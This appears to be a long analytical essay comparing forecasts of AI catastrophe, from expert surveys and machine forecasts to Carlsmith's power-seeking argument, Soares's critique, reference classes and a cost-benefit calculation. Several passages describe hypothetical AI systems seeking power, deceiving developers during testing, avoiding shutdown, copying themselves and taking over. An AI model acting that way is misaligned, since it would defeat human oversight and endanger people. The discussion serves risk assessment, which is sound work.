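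In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute began asking AI models a very similar question every week. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) introduced the institute's Automated AI Risk Outlook, which takes the median of four leading models' forecasts. According to the project's page, each model searches the web, reads sources and submits a probability with its reasons. On 10 September the median forecast for an AI catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity was 0.47% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. The 2050 and 2100 figures are between two and three times what the human experts gave.

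Individual forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5% (Anthropic's Opus 5) to 7.5% (OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra). With only four models, the headline number is the average of the middle two, so replacing one model could change it noticeably even without any new events in the world.

The launch post also mixes up these outcomes. It contrasts the experts' low figures with a 25% chance of human extinction that it attributes to Dario Amodei, though his own wording was much vaguer.

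### A million deaths, or $100 billion

A Delphi study produced much higher probabilities for the next five years than the panel did, but for a much broader range of harms. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts came from 37 countries and included academics, policy advisers and people from industry, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. For each of 24 risks, they divided their probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030.

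Assuming that organizations and governments add no new safeguards, the panel's mean estimate of the probability of catastrophic harm was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest mean was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. Its 95% interval, 16.9% to 26.4%, describes uncertainty in the average, and individual experts' estimates varied more widely.

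Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* reported this as a roughly 20% chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do widespread harm "that could kill millions". But an outcome didn't have to kill anybody to count as catastrophic. It could instead cause more than $100 billion in damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a whole civilization, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The threshold for deaths was more than a million. Hurricane Katrina caused over $100 billion in damage and killed fewer than 2,000 people. The US Transportation Department values a statistical life at $14.2 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to about 7,000 deaths, and a million deaths equivalent to $14.2 trillion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have concentrated on whichever harm was easiest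 to quantify. They describe the percentages as summaries of belief, not calibrated frequencies.

The 24 probabilities can't be added up either. If the 18 leading risks were separate and each had a 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe by late 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. But the risks overlap heavily. An AI-assisted bioweapon, for example, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. The study doesn't show how much this overlap would lower the total.

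The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated the probability of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050, the median superforecaster 70%, and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters both put the chance by 2031 at one in four or less. The Delphi panel gave a probability nearly as high, 21.5%, to catastrophe from one risk alone, with a much higher threshold for deaths. Either the Delphi panel's members are more worried, or much of their 21.5% consists of harms that the other panel's question leaves out.

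### The figures together

The table groups the main results by outcome. Figures from different groups shouldn't be averaged.

| Outcome and deadline | Who answered | Central figure | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment, no deadline | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (Grace and colleagues) | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | Middle 90%: 0% to 70% |
| The same | 241 language models, 2026 (Kauk) | Median 10%, mean 10.2% | Middle 90%: 3.5% to 15.8% |
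| Extinction by 2100 | AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Median 3% | Mostly from about 0.1% to near certainty |
| The same | Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Median 0.38% | Highest about 100 billion times the lowest, leaving out zeros |
| Death of a tenth of humanity by 2050 | Expert panel, 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median 2% | 1% with slow AI progress, 5% with rapid |
| The same | Four AI models, September 2026 (Forecasting Research Institute) | Median 6% | 1.5% to 7.5% |
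| Death of a tenth of humanity by 2100 | Expert panel, 2026 | Median 5% | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid |
| Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in damage, or comparable intangible harm, by late 2030 | 272 experts, 2025 (Saeri and colleagues) | Mean 21.5% for the highest of 24 risks | 95% interval for the mean: 16.9% to 26.4% |
| At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Expert panel, 2026 | Median 62% | Superforecasters 70%, public 35% |

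### Who answers

Only 15% of the researchers Grace and colleagues reached took part. If the other 85% would have given a mean of 8%, the mean for everyone would be about 9% instead of 16%. The team kept its invitation vague and offered $50 so that people would be less likely to take part just because they were worried about AI. It also compared the people who answered with those who didn't and found no sign of a large bias. But respondents who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher figures, and it is hard to know whether they understood the danger better or had started out more worried.

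A self-selected audience can give a very different answer. People attending a public event at Harvard on AI's risk to humanity gave a mean of 50.5% on nearly the same question, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The paper lists other possible reasons for the gap: the wording differed slightly, the audience picked from bands of percentages instead of typing a number, and AI had advanced for more than two years since the researchers' survey. But a slight change in wording is unlikely to raise the answer from 16% to 50%, and most of the difference probably comes from who chose to attend.

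The tournament's experts were not a neutral sample either. About 42% of them had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which treats AI as one of the gravest dangers, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could have inflated the experts' estimates, though people who already thought the danger was serious would also be more likely to attend and to become experts on it. Choosing ordinary AI researchers instead doesn't solve the problem. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many AI experts were highly skilled in machine learning but had limited exposure to the central concepts of AI safety.

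### Wording, round numbers and averages

A third group in the 2023 survey, of 661 researchers, estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause extinction or disempowerment. Their median was 10%, twice the figure for AI advances in general. The two figures are inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could lead to these outcomes. Each researcher saw only one version of the question, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But people often judge a specific story to be more likely than the broader category it belongs to, and mentioning a cause may have been enough to double the median.

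The same survey has an even bigger inconsistency about timing. In the combined forecast, machines had a 50% chance of being able to do every task better than humans by 2047, but didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks.

The most extreme example comes from a test that the Forecasting Research Institute ran alongside its tournament. College graduates estimated existential risk from AI in two different ways, and the answers differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, as Grace and colleagues note. Those who first saw the odds of very unlikely events gave far lower figures. People asked for a percentage may treat 1% as the lowest reasonable answer unless they have just seen much smaller probabilities, such as those of one-in-a-million accidents. AI researchers are more used to probabilities and may be less easily swayed,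 but nobody has shown that they are unaffected.

People also like round numbers. A researcher who says 5% may mean that the risk is small but worth taking seriously, and when enough people do this, the median can stay at exactly 5% while opinions change. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, ChatGPT came out and the forecast date for machines outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years closer. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5%, and the mean rose only from 15.7% to 16.2%. Perhaps researchers didn't think earlier arrival made AI more dangerous, or perhaps many of them were giving a conventional answer that was never closely tied to their forecasts.

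The choice between mean and median matters almost as much as the wording. If nine people say 2% and one says 90%, the median is 2% and the mean is 10.8%. An analyst who thinks each of the ten is equally likely to be right should use the mean, because a one-in-ten chance that the true probability is 90% adds nine percentage points to the overall probability. If the 90% came from someone who misread the question or wanted to make a point, the median is safer. Using the mean from the 2023 survey makes any precaution look more than three times as valuable as using the median does. The Delphi study reports means, while the tournament and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel report medians, which may be one more reason the Delphi figures are higher.

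### Copied answers

Kauk doubts that the 241 language models' estimates were independent. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, polls, experts or forecasters, and the original survey question was probably in their training data. Their estimates may largely reflect an average of what people have written about AI risk, adjusted by the companies that trained the models. Averaging many estimates works because independent errors tend to cancel out, but models trained on much of the same text are likely to share errors. Their close agreement is therefore weak evidence that 10% is correct.

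Copying explains the probabilities in the Automated AI Risk Outlook less fully. Its models can search the web and could have found the institute's own expert forecasts, but they gave higher probabilities than those experts did. They could be copying someone more pessimistic instead.

People also copy each other's estimates. The briefing for the tournament's AI questions listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%, so any participant who was unsure could see what answer was considered reasonable.

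It can also be unclear whose opinion a number represents. One question to the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked members to predict what percentage of their fellow panelists would later say that a given scenario of AI progress had come true. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported the answers as the probability of the scenario itself. But someone who is sure that 30% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario should answer 30%, even if they are certain that those people will be wrong. Readers pointed out the problem, and the institute corrected both its report and the post that launched the panel, according to comments on its *Introducing LEAP*.

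### How well have the forecasters done?

The tournament's long-run forecasts are almost impossible to test by waiting. The AI experts put the probability that AI would not cause human extinction before 2031 at 99.98%, and the superforecasters put it at 99.9999%. Survival to 2031 would therefore favor the superforecasters by a factor of only 1.0002, far too little to change anyone's mind about which group to trust.

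The organizers tried to get around this by rewarding participants for predicting what other forecasters would say. The 20% of superforecasters who were best at these predictions put the probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. There is some evidence that people who are good at predicting others' answers also make more accurate short-run forecasts, but nobody knows whether this holds for events 80 years away.

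Some of the tournament's questions about AI progress have since been settled, and both groups did badly on several of them. In July 2025, AI systems performed at gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. The superforecasters had expected the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 to cost about $35 million, and the experts had expected about $65 million. OpenAI's chief executive said in 2023 that GPT-4 had already cost more than $100 million.

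The pattern seems to have continued. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared a range of forecasts with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The result suits Todd's March 2025 argument that AI might match human abilities by 2030, although he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

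This is a good reason to distrust the superforecasters' expectations about AI capabilities, but a forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that it won't kill everyone. In a follow-up survey to the tournament, the superforecasters put the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.225%, or 1% if AI reached human-level general intelligence by 2070. The higher estimate is more than four times the lower one, but still only a third of the experts' original 3%. The experts would presumably raise their own figure under the same assumption, so the superforecasters' expectation of slower AI progress explains only part of the disagreement.

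*Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, from the same institute, describes a 2025 study in which experts and superforecasters estimated how AI would affect the risk of a human-caused epidemic. The experts' median estimate for an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain abilities in biology. They didn't expect those abilities until at least 2030, but testing showed that some AI systems already had some of them. By the experts' own reasoning, the higher figure may have applied when they gave the lower one. They also thought that screening orders for synthetic DNA and putting safeguards on AI models would bring the risk back close to 0.3%.

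The tournament's settled questions do not show that either side is better calibrated about catastrophe. The institute's own 2025 review found that the experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on questions about AI, climate and other subjects, and that there was no clear relationship between people's short-run accuracy and how worried they were about extinction.

The AI forecasters have a stronger recent record. In July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test of predictions about real events, which is part of the institute's case for publishing machine forecasts of catastrophe. Alexander (2026) argues in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers now need to learn how far this success extends beyond ordinary questions, for instance to forecasts of how one event would change the chances of another. Unlike an election, an AI catastrophe has no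 similar past cases for a forecaster to learn from.

Smaller disasters may offer a partial test of these probabilities. The Automated AI Risk Outlook also forecasts AI incidents that do much less harm, and Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that people can observe these losses and may learn something from them about the larger risks. If such incidents prove several times more common than the models predicted, it would be reasonable to raise the estimates for larger disasters too. It would be harder to say by how much, because an AI error that shuts down a power grid might have little in common with a system that deliberately escapes human control.

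## Which assumptions push an estimate of AI catastrophe up or down?

Most people in these surveys gave a number without having to explain it. A few researchers have also published their reasoning, with a probability for each step, so readers can replace any probability they doubt with their own and see how much the final estimate changes.

The philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote *The Precipice* (2020), gave one of the shortest calculations. He put the chance that AI reaches human level within a century at about 50%, and the chance of an existential catastrophe if it does at about 20%, which gives 10% overall. Someone who agrees with Ord but is sure that such AI is coming would get 20%. Someone who thinks it would be a tenth as dangerous would get 1%. But the 20% combines most of the disputed questions about AI risk into one number, including whether AI systems would turn against people and whether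 people could stop them.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, split the argument into six premises and estimated how likely it is that all six come true by 2070. He gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

1. Capability (65%). Developers can build, at an affordable price, AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. The systems also make plans, and understand how having more power would help with them.
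2. Incentives (80%). Companies and governments have strong reasons to build such systems. Carlsmith's main doubt was that collections of narrower tools might do the same work without this kind of planning.
3. Alignment difficulty (40%). It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build systems that would, but that look good enough to deploy.
4. Damage (65%). Some deployed systems do seek power, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina.
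5. Disempowerment (40%). The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. Catastrophe (95%). Losing power in this way is an existential catastrophe. This could be false if the AI systems went on to create a good future.

Multiplying the probabilities of the six premises, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, gives about 5%. All six premises could hold without everyone dying, so the 5% figure is not a probability of extinction.

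Carlsmith considered his 5% estimate imprecise. When he tried low and high values for the premises, his estimate ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and he wrote that his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. Changing just two premises can produce much of that range. Raising the probabilities of alignment difficulty and disempowerment from 40% to 80% each increases the overall estimate to 21%, while lowering both to 20% reduces it to 1.3%.

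In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate was now above 10%, without giving a reason or new figures for the premises. Raising the capability premise to 100% would bring the product only to 7.9%, and raising the incentives premise to 100% as well would bring it to 9.9%. So unless he had begun to give more weight to disasters that don't fit the six premises, he must have become more pessimistic about what happens after people build these systems. The change was plausibly in the disempowerment premise, which he had said he was thinking of revising in an exchange published six months earlier. His reason was that if AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage, it may be able to go much further.

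That exchange was with Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has warned about AI for many years. Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021) gives his own quick figures for the six premises. A group of superforecasters also reviewed Carlsmith's report and settled on their own figures in May 2023.

| Premise | Carlsmith, 2021 | Soares, 2021 | Superforecasters, 2023 |
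|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 65% | 85% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 90% | 58% |
| Damage | 65% | 95% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 95% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 100% | 40% |
| Product | 5% | 69% | 0.2% |

Soares's product is about 330 times the superforecasters'. Disagreement over disempowerment accounts for a factor of 19, and disagreement over damage for a factor of 3.8. The premises that powerful AI is on its way and that people will want to build it together account for a factor of only 1.2, so Soares and the superforecasters would be almost as far apart even if they agreed completely about when advanced AI will arrive.

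### Would AI systems seek power?

In January 2025, Gowers argued in a recorded conversation with MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everybody. The recording was never released, and Gowers now counts his arguments from that time among those that come to mind first and have well-known answers. One answer is that planning doesn't require feelings. A chess program takes its opponent's queen because that helps it win, even though it has no desire for the queen. Similarly, a system with almost any long task will do better if it has more money and computing power and nobody switches it off.

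Some researchers have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems would tend to seek power. In a toy example, a robot must choose between two doors, one leading to an off switch and the other to three rooms. If the robot's goal is equally likely to be any of the four outcomes, it will choose the door with the rooms three times out of four. Alexander Turner and colleagues published a far more general result of this kind in 2021. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that such theorems face five challenges, which he applies to Turner's model and an earlier one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Soares. Even the toy example has obvious gaps, since developers don't choose a system's goals at random and avoiding an off switch falls far short of disempowering humanity.

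Katja Grace, who led the survey of AI researchers, raised another doubt in her 2022 essay *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*. An AI's values might differ from ours without causing disaster. Image generators learn from examples to draw convincing human faces, although nobody could write down all the rules for what a face looks like. Perhaps AI systems can learn human values equally well.

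Yudkowsky and Soares are much more pessimistic. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training produces goals its designers didn't choose. They compare training to evolution, which selected humans for having children but produced humans who invented condoms. Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, adds that training an AI on people's approval teaches it to do what they approve of, which is not always good. He says an AI trained this way by slaveholders would have learned to defend slavery.

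Carlsmith thinks the comparison with evolution is weaker than it looks, because developers can watch for the problem and try to correct it, which evolution did not do. That seems right, so the analogy alone doesn't justify putting alignment difficulty at 90%. But Grace's example doesn't justify a very low figure either, because a system could learn exactly what people value, as a con artist does, and use that knowledge to pursue other goals.

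### Would people notice in time, and could they still win?

Carlsmith put the chance of a trillion dollars of damage at only 65%, in large part because he expected smaller accidents to come first and frighten people into acting. Soares expects people to fail to act on any warning they get. He describes Covid-19 as a 10-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics, and predicted that governments still wouldn't ban research that makes viruses more dangerous, though few people benefit from it. AI companies would have far more money and influence to resist a ban.

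Carlsmith found the comparison fairly compelling but mentioned the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, which did much less harm than Covid but turned many countries against nuclear power. He described a case in which an AI crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people before anyone gets it under control. He thought this could lead to worldwide bans on research, and even threats to bomb large computing centers. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might be enough, but he didn't expect one, because he thought few systems would be able to kill 50 million people but not everybody.

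Soares and Carlsmith disagree about warnings largely because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Soares thinks small improvements in the quality of thought can produce sudden jumps in what it achieves. Trained software engineers can do things in a hundred thousand hours that six-year-olds can't do in a million. If AI passes through the equivalent of adolescence in a weekend, there may be no time for an accident that serves as a warning. Carlsmith thought this example had some force, but noted that the first aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet, and that it took years before aeroplanes could cross an ocean.

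*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case for a slow transition. They argue that even very capable AI will take decades to change the world, as electricity did, because organizations adapt slowly and are most careful where mistakes are most dangerous. A system would have to work well in minor jobs before anybody trusted it with important ones. Meanwhile, engineers could limit its permissions, monitor what it does and build in ways to shut it down. They don't think safety depends on getting a system's goals exactly right.

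This is a strong argument about hospitals and banks, but it may not apply to AI companies, which can use a new model to help design its successor as soon as they finish training it. Testing a system in minor jobs also works less well if the system can tell it is being tested. Carlsmith expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems unless systems actively deceived their developers, and he wasn't sure how common such deception would be.

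An AI system that escaped control would still have to defeat everybody else. Grace argues that humans dominate other animals partly because they cooperate and build on one another's knowledge, so a clever AI wouldn't automatically dominate humans. Humans would also have tools and AI systems of their own. Soares thinks advanced biotechnology, microscopic machines or unlimited hacking would easily be enough for an AI to win. Carlsmith agrees these are frightening, but finds takeover much harder to imagine without them.

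I would give this question more attention than any other in the calculation, because the estimates differ by a factor of 19 and nobody has observed such a contest. The superforecasters' 5% looks low, since it assumes that AI systems have already sought power and done a trillion dollars of damage. Soares's 95% leaves almost no chance of the kind of recovery that both he and Carlsmith could imagine.

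### What the evidence of 2026 bears on

Recent progress has mostly made the first two premises more likely. Todd found that almost everyone underestimated how fast AI would improve, and companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. But even if both premises were certain, Carlsmith's other figures would limit the estimate to 9.9%, about double his original.

Measurements of how much AI speeds up AI research also matter because people have less time between a warning and a disaster if each generation of systems helps to build the next one sooner. That should raise the figures for damage and disempowerment too. The size of the increase depends on whether the speed-up continues and whether safety research speeds up with it.

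Incidents in which agents exceed their instructions bear mainly on alignment difficulty. They are evidence that developers deploy systems whose behavior they can't fully predict. They are also the kind of early warning Carlsmith hoped for, so how companies and governments respond is evidence too. But an agent may overstep because it misunderstood a task, which is weaker evidence of power-seeking than a deliberate attempt to gain resources. Small incidents also can't settle whether humans would recover control from a far more capable system. The last premise, that losing power would be a catastrophe, is partly an ethical claim that no incident can settle.

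### Does multiplying many steps make the answer too small?

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, and so at most about a 2% chance overall. By late March 2016, Trump had passed four of the stages. If his chance at each of the other two had still been 50%, his overall chance would have been 25%, but prediction markets put it at 75%. *Multiple stage fallacy*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, uses this example to explain a mistake that Yudkowsky thinks is common in arguments about the future.

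Silver's error was probably failing to imagine how much he would have learned about Trump by the fifth stage. His low starting figure was more understandable, since Trump's success surprised many people. A candidate who has survived four stages is probably stronger than he looked at the start. People also tend to avoid extreme probabilities, so adding more stages can make almost anything look unlikely. Soares suspects that this happened to Carlsmith. Someone who gives every premise about 50% will get about 12.5% with three premises and 1.6% with six, whatever the premises are.

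Carlsmith replied that some claims do need many things to be true and deserve low odds, such as the claim that someone will be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark, shortly after winning the lottery. He had also tried a version with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This agreement is weak evidence, because he had deliberately kept his figures consistent between versions.

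Better evidence comes from people who estimated the risk both step by step and directly. The superforecasters' single probability for all six of Carlsmith's premises together was 1%, five times the product in the table. Some of that gap may come from multiplying medians, which needn't give the median of everyone's products. *'Dissolving' AI Risk* (Bates, 2022) describes a separate survey of 42 people interested in AI risk. Their average answers to six similar steps multiplied to 18.7%, while their average direct answer was 23.2%. Multiplying gave a lower result both times, but the direct answers could be the mistaken ones if people forgot how many things have to go wrong.

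The problem also appears in the estimate that Harms criticizes. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make them safe, a 30% chance that better methods fail too, a 40% chance that nobody shuts them down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that they can then defeat humanity. The product is 2.6%. The blogger said that each figure already assumed the earlier failures. But if ordinary training has failed, making the agents safe is probably harder than it seemed, so the better methods are more likely to fail as well. Raising the chance that they fail from 30% to 60% doubles the product to 5.2%.

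### One chain or many routes?

A chain of premises also leaves out disasters that happen in other ways. Bentham's Bulldog added 8% for people misusing AI, about three times the figure for the whole five-step chain. Carlsmith's estimate also excludes misuse. He called it a lower bound even for power-seeking AI, because a system might seek power without meeting every premise, and he would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

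*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes several routes to catastrophe, including AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, people who use AI to do harm, and competition that leads companies to deploy unsafe systems. People might also hand over decisions gradually until they can't take them back, with no single disaster along the way. The paper gives no probabilities and argues that multiplying the same set of factors for every route would hide the differences between them. Each step in each route, it argues, needs its own evidence. Extinction needs the most evidence, because even an unprecedented disaster would leave scattered survivors unless something prevented them from adapting.

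Soares would go further and start from what survival requires. Suppose humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the alignment problem turns out to be fairly easy, and researchers take the problem seriously. Multiplying illustrative chances of 50%, 75% and 60% gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Carlsmith answered that humanity might not need all three. For example, a careless research community could still solve an easy problem.

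Listing many routes to disaster can make an estimate too high, just as listing many required steps can make it too low, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* suggests. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance of at least one disaster, and a worried person can always raise the total by adding more routes. Harms gives a similar example. Someone who finds a 99% chance of surviving superintelligence reasonable for any given year will conclude that humanity has a 63% chance of dying within a century. A useful check is to write out both the argument for disaster and the argument for survival, and see whether the two probabilities add up to 100%.

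### Averages and typical values

Bates used the 42 survey responses to argue that an average estimate can be much higher than most of the results behind it. Suppose that an AI catastrophe requires two steps, and that for each step half the experts say 90% and half say 10%. The average for each step is 50%, so multiplying the averages gives 25%. But if you pick one expert's answer for each step at random and multiply the two, you get 81% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 1% a quarter of the time. The average is still 25%, but three times out of four the result is below 10%.

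Bates did this 5,000 times with the real answers to the six steps, which assumed that advanced AI had already been invented. More than half of the results were below 3%, and the geometric mean of their odds was equivalent to a probability of about 1.6%. A geometric mean multiplies values instead of adding them, so a few very low results pull it down a lot. About one result in 20 was 50% or higher. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low, but that if we don't, it may be very high.

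The 1.6% reasonably describes a typical result, but an expected-value calculation needs the ordinary average, as it did with the survey answers. Because Bates picked the answer to each step independently, the average of the 5,000 results should still be close to 18.7%. Using 1.6% instead would make a precaution look less than a tenth as valuable.

Picking the answers independently also combines optimists' answers with pessimists'. In the two-step example, if the same experts are pessimistic about both steps, the pessimistic half get 81% and the optimistic half get 1%. The average is then 41%, rather than the 25% that comes from picking independently. The spread of the results measures disagreement among 42 people, not the share of possible worlds that are dangerous.

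Still, the spread matters when research could narrow it. Learning whether the risk is nearer 1% or 50% might be worth the money before taking an expensive precaution. Bates found that the most useful thing to learn was whether a misbehaving AI could gain enough power to overcome humanity. The average estimate for that step was 57% among all respondents and 76% among the 14 who called themselves experts.

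### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute held its follow-up debate between sceptics and concerned experts in April and May 2023, and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The debate was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven of the 22 participants were sceptics, including nine superforecasters and two experts in the field. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom the organizers found through the effective altruism movement, including Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study.

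Over eight weeks, participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Many participants said the arguments in the study weren't what had changed their minds.

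The organizers checked whether the two sides had misunderstood each other, and found that each could summarize the other's case well. But one reader of the results noticed an important exception. The sceptics' summary left out the concerned group's opening point, that survival requires many things to go right. This is the same dispute Soares and Carlsmith had about whether to multiply the steps to disaster or the steps to safety.

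The participants also looked for cruxes, questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems, or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Such a finding would worry the sceptics, who gave little weight to theory but said they would respond to a demonstration, while a finding that AI lacked these abilities would reassure the concerned group. Yet the participants expected one of the strongest questions to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points for a typical pair. AI's much-debated effects on the economy in the next few years hardly mattered to either group's forecast.

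Nor did they disagree about whether powerful AI was coming. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically important mental work, and the concerned group gave 88%. They differed over what would happen next:

- how long AI would take to become far better than humans at everything that matters
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction
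- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

The median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low wellbeing in that time. Part of this agreement comes from the broader definition of disaster, but the sceptics did see a danger from AI. They thought most of it was centuries away, which would give people much longer to prepare.

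These forecasts started from different assumptions about what normally happens. The sceptics relied on the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants looked to what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived.

### Looking for similar cases

A forecaster can start with a reference class, which is a set of past cases that resemble the new one, find how often disaster struck in those cases, and then adjust for what is different this time. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, the economist Zach Freitas-Groff collected dozens of comparisons for AI that exceeds human abilities. His estimate of the probability that such AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which comparisons he chose and how he combined them.

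The low figures come from comparing AI with other dangers that people have thought might end humanity, such as asteroids, exploding stars and biological weapons. The estimates for these average about 0.005% over 50 years. But an asteroid doesn't make plans or respond to attempts to stop it, as an AI might. Comparisons with the arrival of a more capable species give an average of 6.7%, with a high of 67%. Those cases do involve intelligence, but mammoths, unlike AI developers, could not design or test the humans who hunted them.

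Past inventions may seem a fairer comparison, since AI is an invention. None has wiped out humanity, but that doesn't make the probability zero. Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical rule for estimating the chance of something that hasn't happened yet. After *n* dangerous inventions and no extinctions, the rule gives the next one a probability of

0.5 ÷ (*n* + 1)

The estimate is about 6.3% if there have been seven dangerous inventions and about 0.6% if there have been 81. These figures are close to the ends of the range Freitas-Groff reports for this class, so the result depends heavily on whether you count nuclear weapons as one invention or several. The fact that no invention has caused extinction so far is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because nobody would be here to count the inventions if one had.

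Freitas-Groff's figures for takeover range from 5% to 60%, with averages between 16% and 26%, and are much higher than those for extinction. Most measure the share of resources that AI might control, using comparisons such as how much of the Earth's land humans use. A figure of 20% could therefore mean that AI systems control a fifth of the world's resources while humans keep the rest, which needn't be a catastrophe. Freitas-Groff expects the probability of existential catastrophe to lie somewhere between the extinction and takeover figures, which is consistent with both Carlsmith's 5% and Ord's 10%.

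## How much does ordinary cost-benefit analysis say to spend on AI risk?

Ord's 10% is also the starting point for the best-known attempt to turn such probabilities into a government budget. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the cost-benefit test that US agencies use for road safety and air pollution to global catastrophe, which they define as an event that kills at least five billion people. In 2025 the Stanford economist Charles Jones used a different method and got far larger sums. Neither result depends on counting future generations.

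### A 1% risk for every American

Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of escaping all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, so the chance of at least one is 17%. Spread evenly over the century, that is about 1.85% per decade. If such a catastrophe kills five billion of the world's nine billion people, each American's risk of dying in one is 5/9 of 1.85%, or 1.03% per decade. Some Americans will die of something else first, which lowers the figure to about 1%, roughly ten times their risk of dying in a car accident.

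Part of Ord's 10% is for permanent disempowerment and shouldn't count as deaths. Shulman and Thornley also acknowledge that the worst danger from AI may be more than a decade away, in which case spreading the risk evenly across decades overstates it for this one. But these doubts matter less than they seem to, because the final calculation uses the number of percentage points of risk a government can remove, not the 1%.

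### The $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley propose a ten-year package that includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, a network that checks waterways and wastewater for new pathogens, nuclear diplomacy and research on AI safety. The items come to about $320 billion, and they allow for up to $400 billion. They assume that the package lowers the chance of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death then falls by about 0.055 points, which across 330 million people saves 181,500 expected lives. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years brings this down to

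$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ = $646 billion

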